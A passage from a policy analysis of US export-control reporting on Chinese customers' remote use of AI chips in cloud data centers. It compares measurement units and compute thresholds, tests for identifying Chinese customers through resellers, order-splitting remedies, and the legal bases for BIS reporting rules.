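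These costs come from licensing, and a reporting rule would leave lenders with much less uncertainty.

Host governments might object less if they collected the information themselves. Allison and Triolo proposed that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. This would cover Chinese developers only if Beijing agreed to take part. Reporting based on the data center's location might work better. Under that system, Singapore would collect figures from its own providers and share totals with Washington. Wong said Singapore already tracks how advanced chips are deployed in its data centers, although a chip's location does not by itself show who rents it.

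### How China might respond

China reacted to the November rule the day after BIS released it. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

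The timing made the threat more serious. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that President Xi Jinping was about to host President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen and that a trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January.

China has retaliated against export controls before. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Tan notes that high American tariffs also contributed to China's response. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year, but China still makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American defense companies need.

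In both cases China was responding to restrictions on trade. A reporting rule would let the rentals continue, so it would probably provoke a weaker response. However, Guo's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" could also apply if Washington made a Malaysian company report on its Chinese customers. That complaint would be harder to make about a rule for data centers in Virginia. For data centers abroad, adding a reporting requirement to licenses that China already opposes would probably cause less friction than imposing a new duty on foreign companies that need no license.

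## Minutes, chip-hours, operations or capacity: choosing the measure

The rules and proposals described so far use different units. Egan and Heim's scheme counts operations, the November 2026 rule measures capacity, BIS's older test uses a customer's share of a data center, and providers bill by the chip-hour. A rental can be very large in one of these units and negligible in another, so which customers a rule covers depends largely on its unit.

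The table expresses the Chengdu company's 90-day rental of 2,000 B200s in seven units. It assumes the company stays connected throughout, the chips average 40 percent of their maximum speed, a chip-hour costs $5 and the data center holds 10,000 B200s.

| Measure | The Chengdu rental | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Session minutes | 129,600 | The number of chips |
| Chip-hours | 4.32 million | The speed of the chips, and how many ran at once |
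| Chip-hours weighted by TPP | 9.8 million H100-hours | How many chips ran at once, and whether they were busy |
| Operations performed | 1.4 × 10^25 | How quickly the customer could perform them |
| Capacity at one time | 72 million TPP | How long the customer had the chips |
| Dollars spent | $21.6 million | The amount of computing, because prices vary |
| Share of the data center | 20 percent | The size of the data center |

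### Minutes and chip-hours

Session minutes record how long a customer is connected. If one customer uses a single chip for an hour and another uses 10,000 chips for an hour, each has 60 session minutes, but the first has used 60 chip-minutes and the second 600,000.

Connection time is a poor guide even to how long the chips were working. An engineer can log in for ten minutes, start a training run and disconnect, and the run may continue for 60 days. Five engineers who share one chip for an hour add up to 300 session minutes, though the chip has worked for at most 60. A law that required providers to report "total access minutes" would therefore have to specify minutes multiplied by chips, or a provider could comply in full and still tell BIS almost nothing about how much the chips were used.

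Chip-hours avoid this problem. They already appear on customers' bills, so Heim and Egan think counting them would not intrude further on privacy. But chip-hours include idle time on reserved chips, and an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

Weighting each chip-hour by the chip's TPP corrects for differences in speed between chips. According to National Law Review, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the numbers. Each step is two operations (a multiplication and an addition), so TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because it processes them twice as fast but each is half as long.

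Weighting by TPP considerably changes the totals in the sample return shown earlier. The three rows add up to 76 million chip-hours, of which B200s account for 69 percent. A B200 has about 2.27 times the TPP of an H100, so the weighted total is about 142 million H100-hours and the B200s' share rises to 83 percent. ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 H100s to one B200 would raise both figures slightly.

TPP is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. It leaves out memory, so it understates how well the H20 runs models. BIS also calculates each chip's TPP at the bit length that gives the highest result. The B300's TPP is one and a half times the B200's because the B300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which mostly helps with running trained models. At the 16-bit precision common in training, the two chips are about equally fast. A return should therefore list the chip models and leave the weighting to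 BIS, which can change the weights later.

### From chip-hours to operations

A provider can convert chip-hours into operations with one formula:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

A chip's utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves on average. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second. To reach 10^26 operations, a customer needs about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. Finishing the run in 60 days would take about 48,800 chips.

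The provider knows how many chips the customer had and for how long, but the other two terms are uncertain. Peak speed depends on the precision the customer chooses, and utilization depends on how well the customer's software works. The table shows how much these affect the answer.

| Chip and precision | Utilization | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Chips needed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
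| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | 65,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | 48,800 |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | 39,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | 24,400 |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | 21,400 |

To be certain of catching every run of 10^26 operations, a provider would have to assume 8-bit precision and 100 percent utilization, and report any customer that reached 14 million H100-hours. A typical 16-bit run would need about five times as many hours to reach 10^26 operations, so many of the reports would concern customers who were far below that threshold.

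As the 8-bit row also shows, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations in half the time on the same chips, although each operation is less precise. TPP-weighted chip-hours do not have this problem.

### A year on 758 chips or a week on 40,000

The November 2026 rule requires a license above 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s. A Chinese company that rented 758 H100s for a year would use 6.6 million chip-hours and, at 40 percent utilization, perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. A company that rented 40,000 H100s for one week would have almost the same totals for chip-hours and operations, but more than 50 times the capacity.

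The second customer finishes in a week what takes the first a year, so it could test an idea, correct it and try again many times before the first had a result. It could also work with much larger models, which need many chips because they do not fit in the memory of a few.

The next table shows how the two kinds of threshold treat such rentals, assuming that each customer is training a model and is the only Chinese customer at a data center outside the United States.

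| Rental | Capacity | Chip-hours | Operations at 40% | License needed? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s for a year | 11.98 million TPP | 6.63 million | 9.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 758 H100s for a year | 12.00 million TPP | 6.64 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 40,000 H100s for a week | 633 million TPP | 6.72 million | 9.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 40,000 H100s for 75 days | 633 million TPP | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

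The capacity rule covers the short, intense rental but misses the long one if the customer rents one chip fewer. A training report with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only the last rental in the table. An aggregate report with no minimum includes all four, but the year on 757 chips and the week on 40,000 would look nearly the same.

The capacity rule can also cover very minor rentals. National Law Review's list of the elements of the license requirement doesn't mention duration, so the requirement appears to apply even if a Chinese company uses 758 H100s for one hour, which would cost $3,790 at $5 per chip-hour.

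Chip-hours have the opposite weakness. A week's use of 40,000 H100s averages about 1,550 chips over the first half of 2027, and an official who saw only the average would not know that one customer had briefly controlled one of the larger AI clusters in the region. One more column in the sample return would fix this. It would give the largest number of each chip model that any one Chinese customer could use at the same time. Providers have this number because they have to assign the chips.

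With chip-hours, chip models and this peak number, BIS could calculate most of the other measures, including TPP-weighted hours, the capacity of the largest customer and an upper limit on operations. But if a provider reported only that a customer performed 10^25 operations, BIS could not tell whether the customer used 800 chips for a year or 40,000 for a week. Chip-hours by model, with a peak number, are therefore the best basis for a report, even if a license requirement continues to use TPP.

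#### Why the same limit is both 750 chips and 330

The figure of about 750 chips, which The Vanguard USA took from TechCrunch, is for H100s or H200s. The same limit is about 330 B200s.

The AI Diffusion Rule caused similar confusion, because a chip count means little without the chip model. The White House described the rule's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is right for H100s, but the same allowance is only about 750 B200s. The figure of 750 now also describes a much lower limit, counted in H100s.

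The two TPP figures also measure different things. The Diffusion Rule's allowance limited how many chips a customer could receive in a year, while the November rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can access at any one time, regardless of when the chips were delivered.

BIS has also used electrical power as a measure of capacity. In its May 2025 guidance, it told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 of them, more than nine times the new limit. Outsiders can easily check a data center's power, but this does not show who is using the chips.

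The 12 million figure could still change. Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the way the rule combines linked data centers as issues companies should consider commenting on.

### Dollars and shares

A dollar threshold would be the easiest for a provider's accountants to apply, since every bill has a total. But the same sum buys different amounts of computing depending on the chip, the length of the contract and the state of the market. At $5 per chip-hour, $10 million pays for 2 million chip-hours, and at $2 it pays for 5 million.

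The price of the Tencent deal alone is not enough to work out how many chip-hours it covers. Its $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s comes to $80,000 per chip, which would pay for about 22 months of continuous use at $5 per chip-hour, or about 44 months at $2.50.

Export controls also raise prices for Chinese buyers by making chips scarcer. The black-market price of a rack of B300s has risen to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If rental prices rose similarly, more Chinese customers would cross a dollar threshold without using more computing power. Revenue is still useful for estimating what a restriction would cost providers, so a return could include it as an extra column.

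Measuring a customer's share of a data center or of a provider's business has a different problem, because the share also depends on other customers. If a Chinese company uses 300 of the 500 H100s at a site, its share is 60 percent. If the operator then adds 200 more for other customers, the company's share falls to 43 percent and BIS's majority test no longer applies, even though the company still has the same computing power.

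Nvidia's requirement that partners provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients has the same weakness. A partner with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and meet the quota. That is about 65 times the limit in the November rule and just enough to perform 10^26 operations in 60 days. A share can show whether a data center exists mainly to serve Chinese customers, which matters for catching front companies, but it is a bad measure of how much computing those customers use.

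### The 10^26 threshold three years on

When Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no existing model had used that many. Heim and Egan supported the figure for this reason, and they expected it to cover the next generation of large models. They called it imperfect and wanted the government to keep adjusting it.

Three years later, the threshold would miss much of what it was meant to find. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. It added that public estimates of its models' computing needs had typically been too high.

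The main reason is that developers have learned to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models released years apart, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in late 2026, which 758 H100s could perform in about 18 days.

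That calculation is rough. It assumes that a rate estimated from past models held steady for three years, and some improvements may only work on large clusters. Chinese developers may also be less efficient than Anthropic and so need more operations for an equally good model. But even a much slower rate of improvement would leave a fixed threshold badly out of date within a few years.

Other researchers have worried that the threshold would eventually cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising their thresholds.

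As developers spend more on computing, more models will exceed any fixed threshold for training computation, which is a reason to raise it, but better methods also let more powerful models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. No single threshold can therefore keep the number of reports small and still cover every model that matters. If Anthropic is right that outsiders have overestimated training computation, forecasts based on such estimates may also overstate how many models will exceed the threshold.

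*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first step to detect models that may be risky, which regulators would then examine through evaluations and risk assessments. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Examining Chinese customers' models would be difficult, because a US agency cannot easily make a developer in Shanghai submit a model for testing. The agency would therefore have to rely more on the threshold for these customers than it does for American developers.

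Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help somewhat. A run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours, which is 4,900 chips for 60 days and costs about $35 million at $5 per chip-hour. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would reach 10^25 in eight weeks, compared with 18 months for 10^26. A customer with 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25, so for a company that rents for about a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations is nearly the same as one of 758 H100s. The week on 40,000 chips would still fall just short of 10^25.

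Anthropic's figures are not an argument against measuring computing power in general. In the same article, Anthropic calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of that research consists of individually small experiments, which a total of chip-hours includes but a threshold for a single training run leaves out.

### Telling training from serving

Chip-hours and capacity are the same whether a customer is training a model or serving a finished one to users. A rule that covers only training is harder to apply, because the provider has to work out which the customer is doing. By the formula above, a company that served a chatbot on 40,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in 73 days without training anything.

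Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that providers could not easily tell the difference. Both later contributed to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which is more optimistic. It argues that providers can tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much computing it has used from information they mostly already have. That information includes bills and basic technical data on how the hardware is running, but not the customer's code or data.

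Bills give the first clues to whether a customer is training a model or serving users. A customer that takes 5,000 connected chips, keeps them all for two months and then returns them all at once is probably training a model. If the number of chips instead rises every morning and falls every night, the customer is probably serving users, most of whom sleep at the same time. But large customers tend to reserve chips for years, so their bills look the same every month whatever they run.

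Network traffic is more informative. During training, each chip processes its own portion of the data, then exchanges results with the others so that they update the same model. Repeating this many thousands of times produces heavy, regular traffic among all the chips in the cluster and very little with the outside world. When a company serves a model, it usually divides the cluster into small groups of chips, each with its own copy. Little traffic passes between the groups, and traffic to and from the internet rises and falls with users' demand. A provider can measure the volume and timing of all this traffic without reading its contents.

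How reliably a provider could use these patterns is uncertain. Heim and colleagues say the data would likely allow providers to develop ways of classifying work, but they don't say providers can do it now. They also list evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer could try to hide a training run by generating false traffic or using a training method in which the chips exchange results less often. Either would probably make the run slower or more expensive, but a company with no other way to get the chips might accept that.

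Ordinary work can also be hard to classify as training or serving. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce many answers, scores them and adjusts the model to produce more of the good ones. Producing the answers takes much of the computing, and on the network it looks a lot like serving. A company may also train on half of its chips while serving users from the other half.

Errors would matter more if providers checked every customer. Suppose a thousand Chinese companies rent chips, ten of them are training large models, and a provider's test is right 95 percent of the time. The test would detect nine or ten of the large runs but also wrongly flag about 50 other customers, so more than four out of five flags would be false. Providers could avoid most of these false flags by first excluding every customer with too few chip-hours for a large run.

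Heim and colleagues note that, even with a good test, a provider cannot tell what kind of data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety evaluation, without access to the customer's code and data. They think confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a chip processes it, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. A Chinese customer would have to agree to take part, and would have little reason to unless its access to the chips depended on it.

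For now, a flag from billing or network data is enough reason for a provider to ask a customer what it is running, but it would be weak evidence for penalizing the customer or a provider that failed to report that customer. BIS could avoid this problem in an aggregate report by asking for all chip-hours and treating any split between training and serving as a separate estimate, with the provider explaining its method.

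## Identifying Chinese customers and detecting split orders

A provider can count every chip-hour correctly and still report the wrong total if it does not know which customers are Chinese. If it files a Chinese company's Singapore office under Singapore, for example, the Chinese total will be too low. Where reporting has a threshold, a customer can also stay below it by splitting one large order into several small ones.

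### Five tests for a Chinese customer

Suppose the Chengdu company sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary rents 1,000 B200s from a Singapore reseller, which rents them from an American provider's data center in Johor. The table applies five tests from US rules and proposals to the subsidiary.

| Test | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's location | January 2026 rule on H200 sales | Not Chinese |
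| Customer's own headquarters | 2023 requirement and November 2026 rule | Not Chinese, if Singapore is its head office |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | All three of those rules | Chinese |
| Beneficial owners, at 25 percent or with substantial control | January 2024 proposal | A foreign company organized in Singapore, whose owners may live in Chengdu |
| Presence on a restricted list | Entity List | Not covered unless BIS has listed it |

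These results assume that somebody has examined the subsidiary. But the American provider's direct customer is the reseller, which is not Chinese on any of the five tests if Singaporeans own it.

A customer's address is the easiest detail to check, but it can mislead. Gao and Hawkins report in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* that, according to officials from Singapore and Nvidia, many Nvidia customers use Singapore as a central billing location, although few chips arrive there. A total sorted by billing address would therefore overstate Singapore's use, and it would also count a French bank's Shanghai office as Chinese. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers remote users who meet either the location test or the ultimate-parent test, so it includes both the French bank's office and a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

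The ultimate-parent test identifies the subsidiary correctly, but it works less well when the ultimate parent isn't a Chinese company. Suppose three founders who live in Shanghai own 60 percent of an AI company whose only head office is in Singapore. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as covering companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, which would exclude this company. Jones Day describes the rule as also covering companies that individuals in those countries own or control, which would include it.

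The disagreement may come from the rule's note on customer checks, which refers to "direct or indirect ownership or control". Holland & Knight thinks the note appears to adopt a broad reading of "ultimate parent". The ownership phrase also sets no minimum share, so a data center might have to ask about a Chinese investor with only a 5 percent stake.

According to the text in AGORA, the January 2024 proposal divided customers only into US persons and everyone else, and counted only individuals as beneficial owners. If one founder held 40 percent of the Chengdu company, the reseller would record that founder's name. If six founders held equal shares, none would reach the 25 percent ownership threshold, though anyone with substantial control would still count as a beneficial owner. The required customer information did not include a parent company's name, so an analyst who sorted the records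 by country of organization would count the subsidiary as Singaporean.

Heim and Egan wanted providers to record key personnel as well as beneficial owners, to identify who was behind shell companies. They expected companies to have the ownership information ready because of a federal disclosure law that took effect in January 2024. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, and the law never applied to foreign companies that had not registered to do business there.

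A restricted list is simple to check and useful for deciding whom to refuse, but it includes only the organizations officials have added. It is nearly useless for measuring total Chinese use, most of which probably comes from companies not on the list.

When totalling Chinese customers' use, the best main test of whether a customer is Chinese is where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A return could separately list customers that have no Chinese parent but are owned or controlled by people in China. Officials could then see how much these borderline cases matter before deciding how to classify them.

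### Why resellers are the weak point

The January 2024 proposal defined a customer as whoever contracts with the provider for an account. In the example, the reseller is therefore the American provider's customer, and the subsidiary is the reseller's. Commerce tried to deal with this by requiring foreign resellers to run their own identity checks.

The November 2026 rule covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, 2026). Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says companies must now ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, as well as who signed the contract.

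The American provider may not be able to find out. The reseller has the subsidiary's contract and payment records and a commercial reason to keep them private, because the provider could offer the subsidiary a better price directly. The reseller might also give a false answer. Gao and Hawkins report that Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about who would use their servers. That case concerned hardware, but a cloud provider that relies on what a reseller tells it runs the same risk.

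#### The public record on Megaspeed

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments set out how they had investigated Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation into potential export control violations.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed.
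- In June 2025, BIS agents and Singapore officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Singapore has investigated potential false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether companies re-exported chips from its territory.

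These investigations concern where the chips went, so they may never show how much computing Megaspeed rented to Chinese companies. Commerce never added Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted it listed for months. A provider that checked customers' names only against that list would have found no reason to report the company.

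RedState reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban, and asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The joint statement contains no answer to his question. A ban or report that names only one company can miss its affiliates, even when investigators are already watching the parent.

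In a reporting system, Megaspeed would be more like a provider than a customer. Nvidia's records could show a Singapore buyer, but Megaspeed would have to identify its own tenants. Resellers and independent data centers therefore need to file their own reports, and officials need other records, such as those of chip deliveries, to check these reports.

#### Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers

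Officials often know which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad but not how much they use. In a November 2026 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models abroad and said Commerce had left this route open despite warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Smaller users are harder to notice. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. A private company would probably leave no such public record.

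#### Reporting what the provider does not know

A return should have a separate line for capacity whose final customer the provider cannot identify. In the earlier sample return, Chinese customers had an average of 12,000 B200s in Johor. If resellers rented another 3,000 to customers the provider could not name, the true number would be between 12,000 and 15,000. Officials would know how uncertain the total was and which resellers to ask first.

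The November rule is stricter because it assumes the worst about customers a data center will not identify. That makes sense for a license because it gives the data center a reason to identify them. But counting every unidentified customer as Chinese would overstate the total.

### What banks learned about splitting

US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 for decades. A customer with $50,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by making ten deposits of $5,000. If a bank knows that several transactions on one business day are for the same person, it must add them together.

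Since 1986, dividing transactions to avoid a report, known as "structuring", has been a separate federal crime. This applies even if the money is legal and each deposit is below $10,000, because the offense depends on why the money was divided. Banks also file suspicious activity reports on customers who appear to be structuring, so the government may still learn about deposits under $10,000.

Official reviews have found the cash reports useful but too numerous for anyone to read them all. Financial institutions filed about 20.8 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement had looked up only about 5 percent of those filed over the previous decade, though some agencies also receive the data in bulk. Investigators told the office that the reports helped them identify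 suspects and trace money. The $10,000 threshold had not risen with inflation since 1972, when it was worth about $73,000 in 2023 dollars, so banks were reporting many ordinary transactions.

In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration also found problems with punishing structuring. In a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over structuring, most of the money came from legal businesses, so a pattern of small deposits was weak evidence of any other crime.

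Cloud reporting should not produce a similarly overwhelming number of reports. Even at the November threshold, Chinese companies could have at most about 1,350 qualifying rentals at once, by the earlier estimate. But a cloud customer may also have innocent reasons to split its orders. Chips are scarce, so a company that needs 5,000 might have to rent 2,000 from one provider and 3,000 from another.

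Punishing a customer for splitting orders would also be harder than punishing a US bank depositor for splitting deposits, because prosecutors would struggle to bring a company in China to court. A cloud rule would therefore have to rely mainly on providers to add up orders and report apparent splitting.

Computing power is also harder to split than cash, because ten separate clusters of 5,000 chips cannot easily do the work of one with 50,000. Heim and Egan note that developers of leading models need large interconnected clusters. For a big training run, several orders at the same provider are a greater concern than orders spread across providers, because chips at one provider can stay connected. Experiments and serving users are much easier to divide among providers.

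### Four proposed remedies

#### Adding up a customer's orders

Suppose four subsidiaries of one Chinese company each rent 12,200 H100s from the same provider for 60 days. At 40 percent utilization, each performs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well below a threshold of 10^26, but together they reach it. The provider would notice this if it grouped customers by ultimate parent instead of treating each account separately.

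The provider must also add up use over time. A window of one business day would be far too short, because a training run can last months. A full year would catch more splitting but also many customers that never trained a large model. About 8,000 H100s running all year at 40 percent utilization reach 10^26 operations, even if the customer uses them only to serve a chatbot.

#### Early warnings

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, Heim and Egan's warnings at 50 and 80 percent would come at about 35 million and 56 million H100-hours. These warnings do little to detect orders split across providers. An order equal to the threshold would trigger the 50 percent warning at both providers if divided equally between two, but if divided equally among three, it would reach only 33 percent at each and trigger no warning.

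#### Counting linked data centers together

Because the November rule counts linked data centers together, an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could make customers easier to track, but an operator could also unlink its sites so that BIS no longer counts them together. The rule also does not combine a customer's chips when the customer rents from two companies whose data centers are not linked.

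#### Matching customers across providers

Heim and Egan suggested using private set intersection to find customers who use several providers. This cryptographic method identifies the names that appear on both of two lists without revealing the other names. They wanted each provider to learn when a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere, without exposing the rest of its business to competitors.

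In one common version, two providers first convert each customer's name into a number, *h*, using the same public formula. Provider A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and provider B raises its numbers to a secret power, *b*, both using arithmetic that makes the secret powers impractical to work out. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's list. The order does not matter:

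(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*

A customer on both lists therefore has the same final number on each. The providers compare these numbers to find the matches, and the other entries remain unreadable.

The method has several limits:

- The names must match exactly. If the Chengdu company uses one subsidiary at provider A and another at provider B, the providers will find nothing unless both enter a shared identifier for the parent.
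- A basic match does not show how much computing the customer used. The providers would need a more elaborate version to add up the amounts.
- The lists must include customers well below the threshold. To find an order split equally among ten providers, each would have to list every customer above 10 percent, or about 7 million H100-hours.
- A provider could add names that are not its customers to find out whom a competitor serves, so somebody would have to audit the lists.

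Comparing lists two at a time would also take 300 comparisons for 25 providers, though versions for larger groups exist.

#### Which remedies need a central body

The table adds a fifth option, in which providers send the government each Chinese customer's name and total use.

| Remedy | Splitting it can reveal | Must one government body see every provider's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up orders over time and across affiliates | Several orders at one provider | No |
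| Warn at 50% and 80% | Large shares of a split order | No |
| Count linked data centers together | One pool spread over several sites | No, if the operators share their records |
| Private set intersection | One customer at several providers | No, but somebody must set and enforce common rules |
| Add up named customers' use nationally | Orders at any provider that reports | Yes |

The fifth option is technically much simpler than private set intersection. If ten providers each reported 7.2 million chip-hours under the same ultimate parent, BIS could add them up to get the full 72 million. But BIS would then have a list of individual companies' computing use, which is much more sensitive than a national total.

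A national total without names also requires a central body to collect figures from every provider, though each provider can combine its customers' figures first. Splitting orders doesn't change the total, so BIS would need to identify individual customers only to find out who was splitting orders.

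## The laws that could compel reports

Congress has never passed a law that specifically requires cloud providers to report how much computing power their Chinese customers use, so the government would have to rely on a broader law. The main candidates are export control law, the president's emergency economic powers, a 1950 law on defense production and a 1976 law on trade statistics. Officials could use any of them to collect some of the information in the sample return, but the laws cover different companies and set different limits on how officials may use the answers.

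### Export control law

To enforce ECRA, BIS's main statute, the Commerce Secretary may demand and inspect the books and records of anyone the Act covers, along with "any other information" they hold. This power is in the section titled *Enforcement*, 50 U.S.C. 4820. The Secretary can also issue subpoenas, and a federal court can order a company to comply with them.

Nvidia is clearly subject to ECRA when it exports chips. A Malaysian data center operator probably is too, because its American chips remain subject to the EAR. It is less clear whether ECRA covers a provider in Virginia. The provider needs no license to rent out its chips, so it could argue that its ordinary rentals give BIS nothing to enforce.

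BIS could reasonably reply that even in Virginia, a provider is barred from knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence, and that the agency cannot easily check compliance without knowing who the provider's customers are. That would help justify asking for the names of large Chinese customers, but it is a weaker reason to ask for the total chip-hours of every Chinese customer, most of whom have no military connection.

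Congress evidently expected BIS to require regular reports. Section 4820 requires BIS to keep the cost of reporting as low as effective enforcement and the "compilation of useful trade statistics" allow, and it does not limit how often BIS can require reports. The mention of statistics helps the case for an aggregate report, but it appears in a provision about reducing costs, so BIS would be unwise to treat it as a separate power to collect statistics.

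#### How quickly BIS could act

BIS could issue a reporting rule without first publishing a draft and inviting comments, because ECRA exempts it from that usual requirement. BIS used this exemption for its January 2026 rule on H200 sales. Before amending the EAR, the administration must notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain why it is making the change.

BIS would still have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, companies can ignore a standard information request unless it carries a valid control number from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Getting a number normally involves two rounds of public comment, the first lasting 60 days and the second 30. An agency can sometimes move faster by reusing a form it already has approval for.

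The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. In principle, BIS could question nine cloud companies without an OMB control number. But OMB presumes that a request to most of an industry reaches at least ten companies, even if the agency sends it to fewer. A few American companies dominate the cloud market, so BIS could not safely avoid the law by limiting a regular report to fewer than ten companies. The law does not apply to an investigation of a specific company, such as Megaspeed.

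#### What BIS could do with the answers

BIS can use information it collects under ECRA to enforce the law against the company that supplied it. It must pass relevant information to other agencies that enforce export controls. It can also share licensing or enforcement information, case by case, with agencies that do not enforce those controls.

BIS must keep the reports confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request them, but the committee cannot disclose confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it would harm the national interest.

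These rules would suit either kind of report. Officials could publish a national total on national-interest grounds while keeping each provider's figures secret. They could also investigate a provider whose numbers looked wrong.

BIS already uses ECRA for recurring reports, including the monthly shipment reports and the recommender filings in its November 2026 rule. BIS posted instructions for the recommender filings on its website and warned that the instructions may change, which suggests it can adjust some details of a report without amending the rule. It has not yet used ECRA to collect data on chip-hours from cloud providers.

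#### Reports in exchange for a license

BIS can avoid much of the argument about its power to demand information by making reporting a condition of a license. An operator then agrees to report in order to get controlled chips. BIS can write this condition into individual licenses without a new rule, and the duty to report can last as long as the license.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales shows how much BIS can ask for. An applicant must list remote users, report how many chips of that model it has shipped to customers in the United States, and show that the combined TPP of those chips exported to China is no more than half the total for US customers. BIS therefore already requires applicants to provide a running total for China, though the total measures chips sold rather than time used.

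The applicant must also verify that a Chinese cloud company using the chips will not pass on models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS approves. To comply, the cloud company would have to watch its customers closely, which would be much harder than reporting their chip-hours.

BIS has previously required reports as a condition of approving foreign data centers. Under a program that began in October 2024, approved data centers could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they had to pass a thorough security review and meet reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*. Although the November 2026 rule abolished it, the program is a useful model for regular reports from operators outside the United States.

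License conditions bind only companies that need a license. If a court ruled that BIS could not require licenses for remote access, the reporting requirements attached to those licenses would end too. The monthly reports on shipments to Malaysia and four other countries are less vulnerable to legal challenge, because ECRA clearly covers physical shipments of chips.

#### Controls on what Americans do

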